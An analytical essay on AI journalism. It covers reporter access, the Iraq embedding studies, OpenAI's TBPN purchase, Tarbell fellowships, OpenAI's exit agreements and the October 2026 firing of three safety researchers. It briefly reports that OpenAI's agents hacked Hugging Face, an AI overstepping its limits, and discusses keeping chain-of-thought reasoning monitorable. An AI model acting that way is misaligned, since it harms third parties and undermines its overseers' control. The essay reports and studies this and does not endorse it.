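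Altman admitted that "we definitely screwed some things up" in the launch. Newton could check that against events, since OpenAI had spent the week publicly reversing its decisions. Altman also said that revenue from selling developers access to its models had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, and that only a very small percentage of people had formed intense attachments to a model. Nobody at the table could check either claim without OpenAI's data. The restaurant was so loud that Newton's phone missed some of the conversation, but nine other reporters were there who could confirm the wording.

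Newton told readers that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. He normally pays his own way at such events, but that would have been awkward at a dinner, so he gave $200 to a charity that protects journalists. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, but he did not vote on the lawsuit because he writes about those companies. Such disclosures address specific conflicts, but not the wish for another invitation, which every reporter at the dinner presumably shared.

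### The argument over access

In their 2026 conversation, Cadwalladr told Hao that technology companies cultivate journalists and drip-feed them information "basically in exchange for propagating the narratives that ...". When she asked how common this still was, Hao answered "Hugely" and blamed the weak finances of journalism. Many publications depend on scoops for traffic and subscriptions, so a company that can supply scoops has power over them.

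Hao's own case supports part of this charge, since OpenAI cut her off over a profile that she thought was "honestly quite nice" to it. But neither woman named an article that a reporter had softened to stay on good terms. That part of the charge most needs evidence and is the hardest to document, because published articles don't show which questions a reporter decided not to ask.

Levy thinks the purpose of access reporting is to put on record how a company works and what it told him, so that critics can cite the article later. He thinks people on any side of the argument about AI should be able to use it. He told CJR that he does not go into a company like Anthropic to "trash them". He lets its people tell their story, and he also talks to outsiders and critics. He does not think this makes him a mouthpiece for exaggerated claims, because he can see what the models do by using them.

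Levy also gave an example of access that still allowed hard questions. While reporting on Microsoft in 2024, he asked for interviews about conduct towards its rival Slack that the European Union was investigating, and about other conduct that US regulators were examining. The article was mostly about Microsoft's success but included material that the company would not have chosen. He thinks this balance made the whole article more credible.

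Levy's defence works best when the record is specific. A critic who wants to know how fast Anthropic's engineers handed their coding over to Claude can use Lewis-Kraus's dated percentages, regardless of how he interpreted them. The defence works less well for subjects that a reporter gave up in exchange for access, because critics have no answers to cite. Levy could reply that other reporters can cover those subjects, and The Wall Street Journal's story about Maduro shows that they do at least sometimes. But this division of labour fails if most newsrooms would rather be invited than cover the subjects that invited reporters gave up.

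### What embedding did to war reporting

The best measurements of whether access changes coverage come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon attached more than 600 journalists to military units, and they lived and travelled with the troops. *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, published in *Contexts*, says media watchdogs expected little from them but "rosy stories about soldiers' courage and homesickness".

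*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) tested that fear on 291 articles about combat from The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune. The articles came from the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, of operations in Afghanistan in 2001 and of the ground war in the Gulf in 1991. Coders rated each article's tone towards the military on six seven-point scales, such as bad to good and foolish to wise, and how trustworthy the troops appeared on four five-point scales. Another five-point scale measured how "episodic" the article was, meaning how far it told the story through particular people and events instead of explaining the wider context.

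| Average rating | Embedded | Not embedded | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone towards the military (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Trustworthiness of troops (out of 5) | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.40 |
| Episodic storytelling (out of 5) | 4.56 | 2.82 | 3.60 |

Embedded reporters wrote more favourably on both measures, and the gap in tone was about as large as the typical spread among articles within each group. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint, the average embedded article was only slightly positive and the average article by other reporters was slightly negative. The watchdogs correctly predicted the direction of the difference but probably overestimated how positive the embedded reporters' stories would be. The largest difference was in storytelling, as embedded reporters wrote about the unit they were with and said much less about the purpose of the war.

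The large amount of embedded reporting did not make coverage of Iraq more favourable than coverage of the two earlier wars, although Pfau and colleagues had also expected that it would. Average tone was 3.70 for Iraq, 3.50 for Afghanistan and 3.90 for the Gulf. A newspaper that had reporters both with the troops and elsewhere could still publish a fairly balanced mixture of coverage.

The study has two weaknesses. First, the coders were public affairs staff from the Department of Defense who were taking a university course. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any bias would have affected both groups of articles equally. That is not certain, because the coders also recorded whether each reporter was embedded, so they knew which group they were rating. Second, the "not embedded" column evidently includes articles from 1991 and 2001, because the group sizes add up to the full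 sample from all three wars. Average tone varied little between the wars, so this is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.85.

Haigh, Pfau and colleagues (2006) reached the same result in a larger follow-up, *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion*. They analysed 452 articles from the same four newspapers, covering three weeks of the invasion and three weeks of the occupation in November 2004. Embedded reporters' articles were again more positive about the military, more trusting of its personnel and more episodic. The coders also found them more authoritative. If ordinary readers react the same way, access makes an article more persuasive as well as more favourable. Haigh and colleagues report that a companion study of television news found the same differences in tone, trust and episodic style. The three studies are not fully independent, though, because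 they share researchers and the 2006 study again used coders from the Department of Defense.

### How far the war findings apply to AI companies

Pfau and colleagues attribute the warmer tone mainly to attachment. Embedded reporters depended on the soldiers for their safety, and people come to trust each other quickly when they are in danger together. Levy was in no such danger, and visitors to Anthropic go back to their hotels in the evening. A few days with pleasant, thoughtful researchers should produce a weaker bond than weeks in a combat unit, so the size of the effect in Iraq is a poor guide to its size among reporters visiting Anthropic.

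The pressure to stay welcome may be stronger at AI companies. The Pentagon ran one programme for hundreds of journalists at once, while Anthropic agreed to Lewis-Kraus's visits individually after reading his pitch. Individual selection also makes it harder to measure how a visit affects coverage. If invited reporters write kinder profiles, the visit may have softened them, or the company may have picked reporters who were already sympathetic. Levy's remark about his reputation for fairness suggests that companies consider a reporter's record.

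The finding about storytelling applies best to these visits, because it doesn't depend on danger or affection. Reporters write about what they can see. At Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus could see Claude's shop in the cafeteria and a researcher typing about bananas, but not a contract with the Pentagon. Outside evaluators with desks inside these companies may see more of their internal systems, but they too work on terms the companies have agreed to.

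Another approach is to study how much AI news relies on industry sources, as Brennen, Howard and Nielsen did in 2018. But a count of sources can't show whether reporters used them because they had access to the company or because it was convenient, since a reporter can rewrite a press release without meeting anyone who works there.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI puts unusual weight on warnings, but that much of this difference disappears after allowing for how negative the coverage is in general. North American reporting on other subjects is also more negative. A study of invited visits would therefore have to compare each profile's tone with the publication's normal tone, and preferably with the same reporter's earlier articles about the company. It would also need a better scale than favourable to unfavourable, because that scale would probably count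 Roose's passage about dread against Anthropic.

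## Who pays for AI coverage: OpenAI's purchase of TBPN and the Tarbell fellowships

Levy and Lewis-Kraus needed Anthropic's permission to enter its offices, but they wrote for magazines that Anthropic didn't own. AI companies and their critics also put money into coverage. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show that often discusses OpenAI. A few months earlier, OpenAI had complained to NBC News that a charity with funding from one of the company's critics was paying the reporter behind an unwelcome story.

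### The talk show

TBPN stands for Technology Business Programming Network. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, who had both founded start-ups, launched it in October 2024 as the Technology Brothers Podcast. Since March 2025 they have streamed it live for three hours every weekday, interviewing executives and banging a giant gong to celebrate good news. About 70,000 people watch each show, according to The Nation (2026), and many are founders and investors. Altman calls it his favourite technology show. He has been friendly with Coogan for more than a decade and invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026).

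OpenAI and TBPN did not disclose the price. The Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, would not discuss that figure with CNN for Gold and Stelter's *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence*. TBPN had 11 staff and said it took in $5 million from advertising in 2025. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN* puts expected 2026 revenue at $30 million, while Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) puts it at $15 million, which may be an older target.

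Even a price of $100 million would have been 20 times the show's 2025 revenue, and OpenAI said it would close the advertising business, so it was evidently not buying TBPN for the income. The closure also made the hosts more dependent on their new owner. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that before the sale, Google had a sponsorship deal with the show to promote its Gemini models. Sponsors can put pressure on a host too, but a show with several sponsors can risk annoying one of them.

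Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who led the purchase, explained it in a memo to staff that OpenAI (2026) published the same day. She wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that OpenAI had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about AI. She wrote that TBPN already had one, so OpenAI would support it instead of building its own. The Information reported that the deal followed a series of public relations stumbles at OpenAI.

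Simo promised that TBPN would keep its editorial independence, which she defined as running its own programming, choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. She also wrote that she wanted to use the hosts' talent for marketing and communications outside the show. TBPN would be part of OpenAI's strategy organisation and report to Lehane, who manages the company's relations with governments and the public. Lehane had previously guided Silicon Valley's lobbying, according to Transformer's profile of him, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Transformer is not a neutral source, because it belongs to the Tarbell Center, the charity in the NBC dispute.

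### Independence to do what?

Lehane told CNN that the contract guarantees editorial independence. Coogan told viewers that he and Hays could say whatever they wanted because they were live and did not have to run anything past anyone. Altman posted that he did not expect them to go any easier on OpenAI.

Broadcasting live makes it hard for an owner to approve remarks in advance, but the owner can still object afterwards. The hosts also now have a second job improving OpenAI's image. In the announcement, Hays said he wanted to move "from commentary to real impact" in how people understand the technology. OpenAI could therefore keep Simo's promise as worded and still get favourable coverage, without anyone having to order the hosts to provide it.

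Martin Peers of The Information made a different objection, which Gold and Stelter quoted. He called the promise irrelevant because he could not imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI even if it were free to. Mike Isaac of The New York Times called the purchase a marketing expense. Both men's publications had ties of their own, as the Times is suing OpenAI and The Information has hosted fellows paid by Tarbell. But the hosts more or less agree with them. "We were never in the scoop industry," Coogan said on the day of the sale, according to TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN*. Hays said that when companies offered them an exclusive, they would suggest taking it to a newspaper or to Bloomberg. Coogan wanted the company to come on the show afterwards and explain its strategy.

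This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI silenced an investigative newsroom, but a weaker one to the worry that viewers will mistake promotion for commentary. Lehane compared the deal with sponsored content and the channels that sports teams run, while OpenAI's newsletter compared it with Bloomberg News and the big American television networks. Viewers know that a team's channel is there to promote the team, but they expect Bloomberg News to report a bank's losses even if the bank is a customer. OpenAI can't claim Bloomberg's credibility for TBPN if it runs the show like a team's channel.

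The hosts' enthusiasm also predates OpenAI's purchase. TheWrap reports that before the sale, Hays complained to The New Yorker about guests who said on air that their products were a big opportunity because they displaced labour. "Say it better," he said. "Paint me a better vision for this technology." He was already giving AI companies unpaid communications advice. But in 2025 he told The Information that he and Coogan could raise about $15 million in outside money within an hour, and that he believed "it would destroy us".

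All these judgments about the sale date from its first week, so they are predictions about how TBPN would treat OpenAI. The best evidence of what happened next is the programmes, which anyone can watch. A fair test would compare episodes from before and after 2 April, since a friendly interview with Altman in May proves little if the February one was just as friendly. It would also compare coverage of OpenAI with coverage of its rivals. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after the sale, and a viewer could time how long the hosts spent on that and on a comparable embarrassment at Google or Anthropic.

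Guest lists are easier to count but harder to interpret, because they don't show why someone is absent. Axios doubted that TBPN would still be able to get interviews with OpenAI's competitors. If their executives stopped appearing, OpenAI might have kept them off, which would break the promise, or they might have declined to help a rival's show. Only the people who book the guests could say which it was, and they now work for OpenAI.

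### The NBC story

In the autumn of 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against non-profit organisations that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor, reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about the reporter's funding. The reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career journalists to cover AI inside established newsrooms. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, warns about the risks of AI and was mentioned in the NBC story. NBC added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

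OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure. Readers of a story about a company and its critics would want to know that one of those critics helps fund the reporter's fellowship, and NBC evidently agreed once OpenAI raised the issue. Tani writes that NBC added the disclosure "quietly", so people who had already read the article probably never saw it. TBPN handled disclosure better, since its hosts announced their new owner at the start of the show.

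But the complaint did not show that anything in the article was wrong. By Tani's account, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. The company declined to comment when he asked. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

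Better evidence comes from outside the fellowship. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reported for Puck that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety non-profit Encode, had described on X how OpenAI served him with two subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) in early August. One was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk.

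Calvin was an opponent of OpenAI, but Kwon took for granted in his answer that the subpoenas existed. OpenAI publicly disputed their purpose. The phrase "legal threats" is partly an interpretation, because a company can need documents for a lawsuit and also be pleased that asking for them frightens a critic. A sceptical reader could reject the phrase and still accept that OpenAI had sent the subpoenas.

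### Tarbell's firewall

Crosson told Tani that Tarbell keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, said the fellows answer to editors there and not to Tarbell. None of them would discuss it on the record. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), another of Tarbell's funders, said it is not involved in coverage decisions. All of these accounts come from people with a stake in the arrangement.

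The firewall also applies only after Tarbell has chosen its fellows. Downes, who writes a blog about learning and media, argues that Tarbell has already used its influence by then. He is right that selection matters, as it does when Anthropic decides which reporter to invite. A charity can influence coverage by picking applicants who already worry about AI, without telling them what to write. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism says that 42% of its fellowship alumni have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, and that some others have accepted 12-month Tarbell-funded extensions. A fellow hoping for an extension has some financial reason to care what Tarbell thinks of her work.

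The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* says that fellows report stories that amplify the donors' concerns. Tani thinks editors should be more careful about accepting such fellows, but he credits them with real scoops and says that some of their work has been positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody in his article identifies a story that a donor changed.

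The most likely effect of the fellowships is more AI coverage. Tarbell says it has supported more than 50 journalists, and a newsroom that gets a free reporter for several months will publish AI stories it could not otherwise have afforded. Each story could be accurate and properly edited, and the donors would still get the extra attention to their subject that they wanted. To measure the increase, a researcher would have to estimate what the same newsrooms would have published without the fellows.

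Tani disclosed that Semafor had also taken a Tarbell fellow, then ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He asked a leading thinker on media ethics about the fellowships, but this person had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to comment.

### Publishers that sell to OpenAI and publishers that sue it

Far more newsrooms have financial ties to OpenAI through licensing deals, in which the company pays publishers to use their articles. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a five-year licence with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. It already had deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times and Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider (Tani, 2024, *AI companies freeze out partisan media*). Nieman Lab (2025) counted 19 publishers and news organisations with ties to OpenAI by January 2025.

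That month OpenAI began to fund newsrooms directly. It agreed to pay for Axios, an American news site, to expand into Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. The arrangement later grew. Columbia Journalism Review describes a three-year deal in which OpenAI pays to start 13 local newsletters and gives Axios staff free credits for its tools, while Axios lets OpenAI train models on its free published coverage. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wanted to find out whether AI could automate everything a local newsroom needs except the journalist and the journalism.

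The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2024, around the time Time magazine agreed to give OpenAI access to 101 years of its archives, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*. AI developers argue that the American doctrine of fair use allows them to train on publicly accessible text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked a federal court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence.

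A lawsuit creates a conflict of interest just as a licence does. The Times would benefit if a judge came to see OpenAI as secretive, and it also employs reporters who write about whether OpenAI is secretive. When the Associated Press signed its licensing deal, Columbia Journalism Review suggested that OpenAI might be seeking such agreements partly because people were suing it. That is a plausible guess about motive, but it concerns OpenAI's legal position more than its press coverage.

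A few examples count against the crudest version of the suspicion that a newsroom will go easy on a company that pays its publisher, or be harsh on one that its publisher is suing. The Financial Times has a licensing deal with OpenAI but published the price of TBPN when OpenAI would not. The Wall Street Journal reported the show's finances. Time has sold OpenAI its archives and has also had four Tarbell fellows, so it has accepted support from both sides of the argument about AI.

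Axios's own story about TBPN is a more awkward example because its text does not appear to mention that OpenAI pays for some of Axios's local newsletters. But Axios did warn in the story that TBPN could come to resemble ordinary company marketing, so the omission looks like a failure of disclosure rather than a sign that OpenAI's money had influenced the coverage. Still, one article can't establish whether the money influences a whole newsroom over three years.

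A researcher could look for a broader effect by comparing a publisher's articles about OpenAI before and after it signed a licence with articles from publishers that did not sign one. As with invited visits, the comparison would have to allow for selection, since the publishers that signed may already have viewed OpenAI favourably. It would also help to know whether reporters knew the terms, since a reporter is unlikely to soften a story to protect a payment she doesn't know about.

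### What a reader can check

It is usually easy to find out who owns an outlet, but a person who sees a two-minute clip of TBPN on X may not think to look. Whom the outlet reports to is more informative but less often public. Readers know that TBPN reports to Lehane because OpenAI said so, and since he oversees the company's messaging, this matters more than the word "independence". NBC's fellow, by contrast, worked under NBC's editors, who could have changed or dropped the story and did not answer to the Future of Life Institute.

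Checking disclosure takes more care, because a publisher can add a note later without saying when. Comparing archived copies of the page may show the date. The first version of NBC's article had no note even though there was funding, so a missing note doesn't rule funding out. An article with a prominent note can still be inaccurate.

The most useful check is whether the facts can be confirmed without relying on the person who was paid to report them. The subpoenas can be, because their recipient described them and an OpenAI executive defended them. A funder's interests should make a reader more careful about the parts that rest on judgment, such as the word "threats" or the decision to cover this dispute rather than another. Checking the facts is less useful for TBPN because much of the programme is conversation, and an interview with Altman could be entirely accurate and still leave out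 the question he least wanted to answer.

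## OpenAI's exit agreements and what employees may tell outsiders

Reporters who cannot get an answer from a chief executive can ask former employees, but for several years OpenAI gave its former employees a strong financial reason to say nothing. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that they could lose their shares if they refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had not known about the threat to the shares. Within a week Piper published company documents with the signatures of several executives, including Altman's.

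### What the agreement did

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, described an exit agreement whose main restrictions were a lifelong non-disparagement clause and a secrecy requirement that barred former employees from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, which is equity that employees have worked long enough to earn and normally assume is theirs.

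Business Insider explained that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay because start-ups offer lower salaries in return for a stake that may later be worth millions. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI with vested equity worth $2 million and thinks the company tested a model carelessly. If she signs the exit agreement and stays quiet, she keeps the equity. If she tells a newspaper what she thinks, she could lose all of it, and the newspaper pays her nothing. Even if she sees only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat, her expected loss from one critical quotation is $200,000. If OpenAI's value triples, that becomes $600,000. The expected loss is largest for people with the most equity, who are often the ones who joined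 early and saw the most. The threat could keep employees quiet even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity.

The secrecy clause made the effect hard for reporters to notice. A reporter who called ten former employees and heard no complaints could easily have concluded that they had none.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, wrote that he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. That he gave up equity to be free to say this is good evidence that he meant it, but not that he was right about OpenAI.

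### Altman's statement and the signatures

Altman replied on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company was already changing them, and apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

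Piper's second report came out on 22 May. In a message to staff that was leaked to Piper, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. The blogger Hasnain quotes him as adding, "the team did catch this ~month ago". So people at OpenAI knew about the problem some weeks before Vox reported it. Piper also published or described three kinds of document.

| Document | Signed by | What it provided |
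|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | Leavers had 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep vested equity |
| Non-disparagement and secrecy agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong silence, in return for equity the person had already earned |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handles employees' equity, 10 April 2023 | Altman | Very broad power to take equity back or to stop its owner selling it |

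The power to block a sale matters because shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange. An employee who kept their OpenAI equity might still have been unable to sell it.

These papers prove that Altman signed a document granting the legal power behind the threat 13 months before he said he had not known about it. They also show that his post's claim that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" misdescribed employees' contracts, though he may have meant it as a promise about how OpenAI would behave. Nothing in the papers contradicts his statement that the company had never taken equity back.

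Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know", which is a reasonable guess, but they do not prove it. His signature establishes only that he had the chance to know and the duty to find out, and chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Other executives signed the exit papers. The word "this" in his denial could refer to the clause in those papers or to the way staff used it on people who were leaving. An email to him about the exit terms, or a witness who had discussed them with him, would settle the question.

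The documents look worse for Kwon. He blamed himself for the team's slowness in spotting a provision that was plainly stated in a letter with his signature. In his defence, the letter mentioned only a release of claims, which is ordinarily a promise not to sue. A reader had to read it alongside the second document to see that OpenAI was also asking departing employees to stay silent.

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov filed the declaration in support of a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He was in a position to know what Altman had told the staff, but whether it was a lie depends on what Altman had read or heard beforehand, which a researcher would not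 usually see. Markov was also working for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, by then.

OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement, to release them from the non-disparagement clause and assure them that the company would not cancel their equity. Bloomberg reported an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. At first, outsiders could not easily check that everybody had received the message, since anyone still under the old terms could not say so. But the release was a real change. The clause had been in place for five years, and OpenAI began releasing people from it five days after a single news story.

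### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. Their most far-reaching request was that companies not punish people who made confidential information about risks public if those channels failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

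In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton described a pattern he thought he had seen before at Meta and Google. In this pattern, a company sets up an idealistic team, loses interest in it and cuts its funding. Some of the employees then go to a reporter or sign an open letter, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

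By the time the letter appeared, OpenAI had largely dropped its restrictions on criticism, but employees still had a duty to protect confidential information. A former employee may now say publicly that OpenAI is reckless, but she may still be in breach of contract if she discloses the test results that made her think so.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the cash rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC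 normally keeps investigations private unless it brings a case, so the public may never learn the outcome of the complaint.

A group of senators questioned OpenAI the same month in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. They pointed out that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers requires strict policies against retaliation and a channel for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

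California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects AI employees who report safety concerns if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It also requires developers to publish certain safety information. Protected employees may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee can show that her report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

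SB 53 gives strong protection to a small group of employees. The engineer in the example would probably have no protection under it if testing were not part of her job, or if she thought the tests were sloppy but did not think they put dozens of lives at risk. The law does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators or newspapers.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report dangers or legal violations to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and contracts could not waive that protection. The bill went to committee. In October 2026, members of Congress were still asking OpenAI for a voluntary promise on whistleblower protection, after the company dismissed three safety researchers.

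### The dismissals of October 2026

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, examine some of its internal records with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that inquiry, and Balesni helped investigate the hack. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

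All three had argued in public that the industry was taking too much risk. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi's blog roundup of reactions to the case, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak and Balesni were especially worried about losing the ability to read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's staff had used these records to work out what its agents did to Hugging Face. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide the steps, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs, so he was campaigning on an issue that divided OpenAI's staff while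 taking part in an inquiry that OpenAI had approved.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the leaker. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings and fired them.

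In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three fired safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They added that OpenAI did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, generally kept employment matters private, and was completing contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the statement in full. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman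 told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

**The researchers' accounts** are longer and differ from one another. Korbak wrote that managers told him, only verbally, that they were firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents, and he believes this was the real reason he was fired. He also told the Journal that he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said one of its vice-presidents wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

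Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies doing. He says he sent Greenblatt his proposal only after the company had authorised him to discuss it, and that he removed the secrets from it first. Greenblatt told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

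OpenAI told Wang that it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. If that is true, either Wang misunderstood what OpenAI had told her or the company had another reason it has not made public.

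Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they were The Information's source. They argue that they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while the inquiry was under way, and that Korbak followed the policies in place at the time.

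OpenAI could answer that last point by producing a dated policy. It has chosen not to argue the details, citing privacy. Employers often give that reason, but it is weaker here because the three have discussed their own cases in public and Balesni invited the company to write to them directly. Some of the evidence may also no longer exist, since messages that disappeared could have either revealed a leak or cleared the people who sent them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

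Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have fired Korbak for using Signal rather than for his opinions, but cared about Signal only because he was using it to talk to METR. Which account is closer to the truth depends on whether it would have fired an employee who broke the same rule while talking to, say, a chip supplier. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how it had treated other people who used unapproved apps. OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from the three for months, which counts somewhat in its favour.

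*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, April 2024) reported an earlier case, in which OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo relied on one unnamed source and could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later claimed that the charge was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. Zvi suspects that OpenAI learned to give fewer details after it told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong and looked worse for it. The two cases may reflect a habit of punishing critics, but a company with valuable secrets would also occasionally fire people for leaking them.

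On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a firing offence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). SB 53 would be of limited use to the researchers because it does not protect disclosures to METR. Their complaints to managers about monitoring might qualify for protection if they could show that they had reported a specific and substantial danger.

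### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

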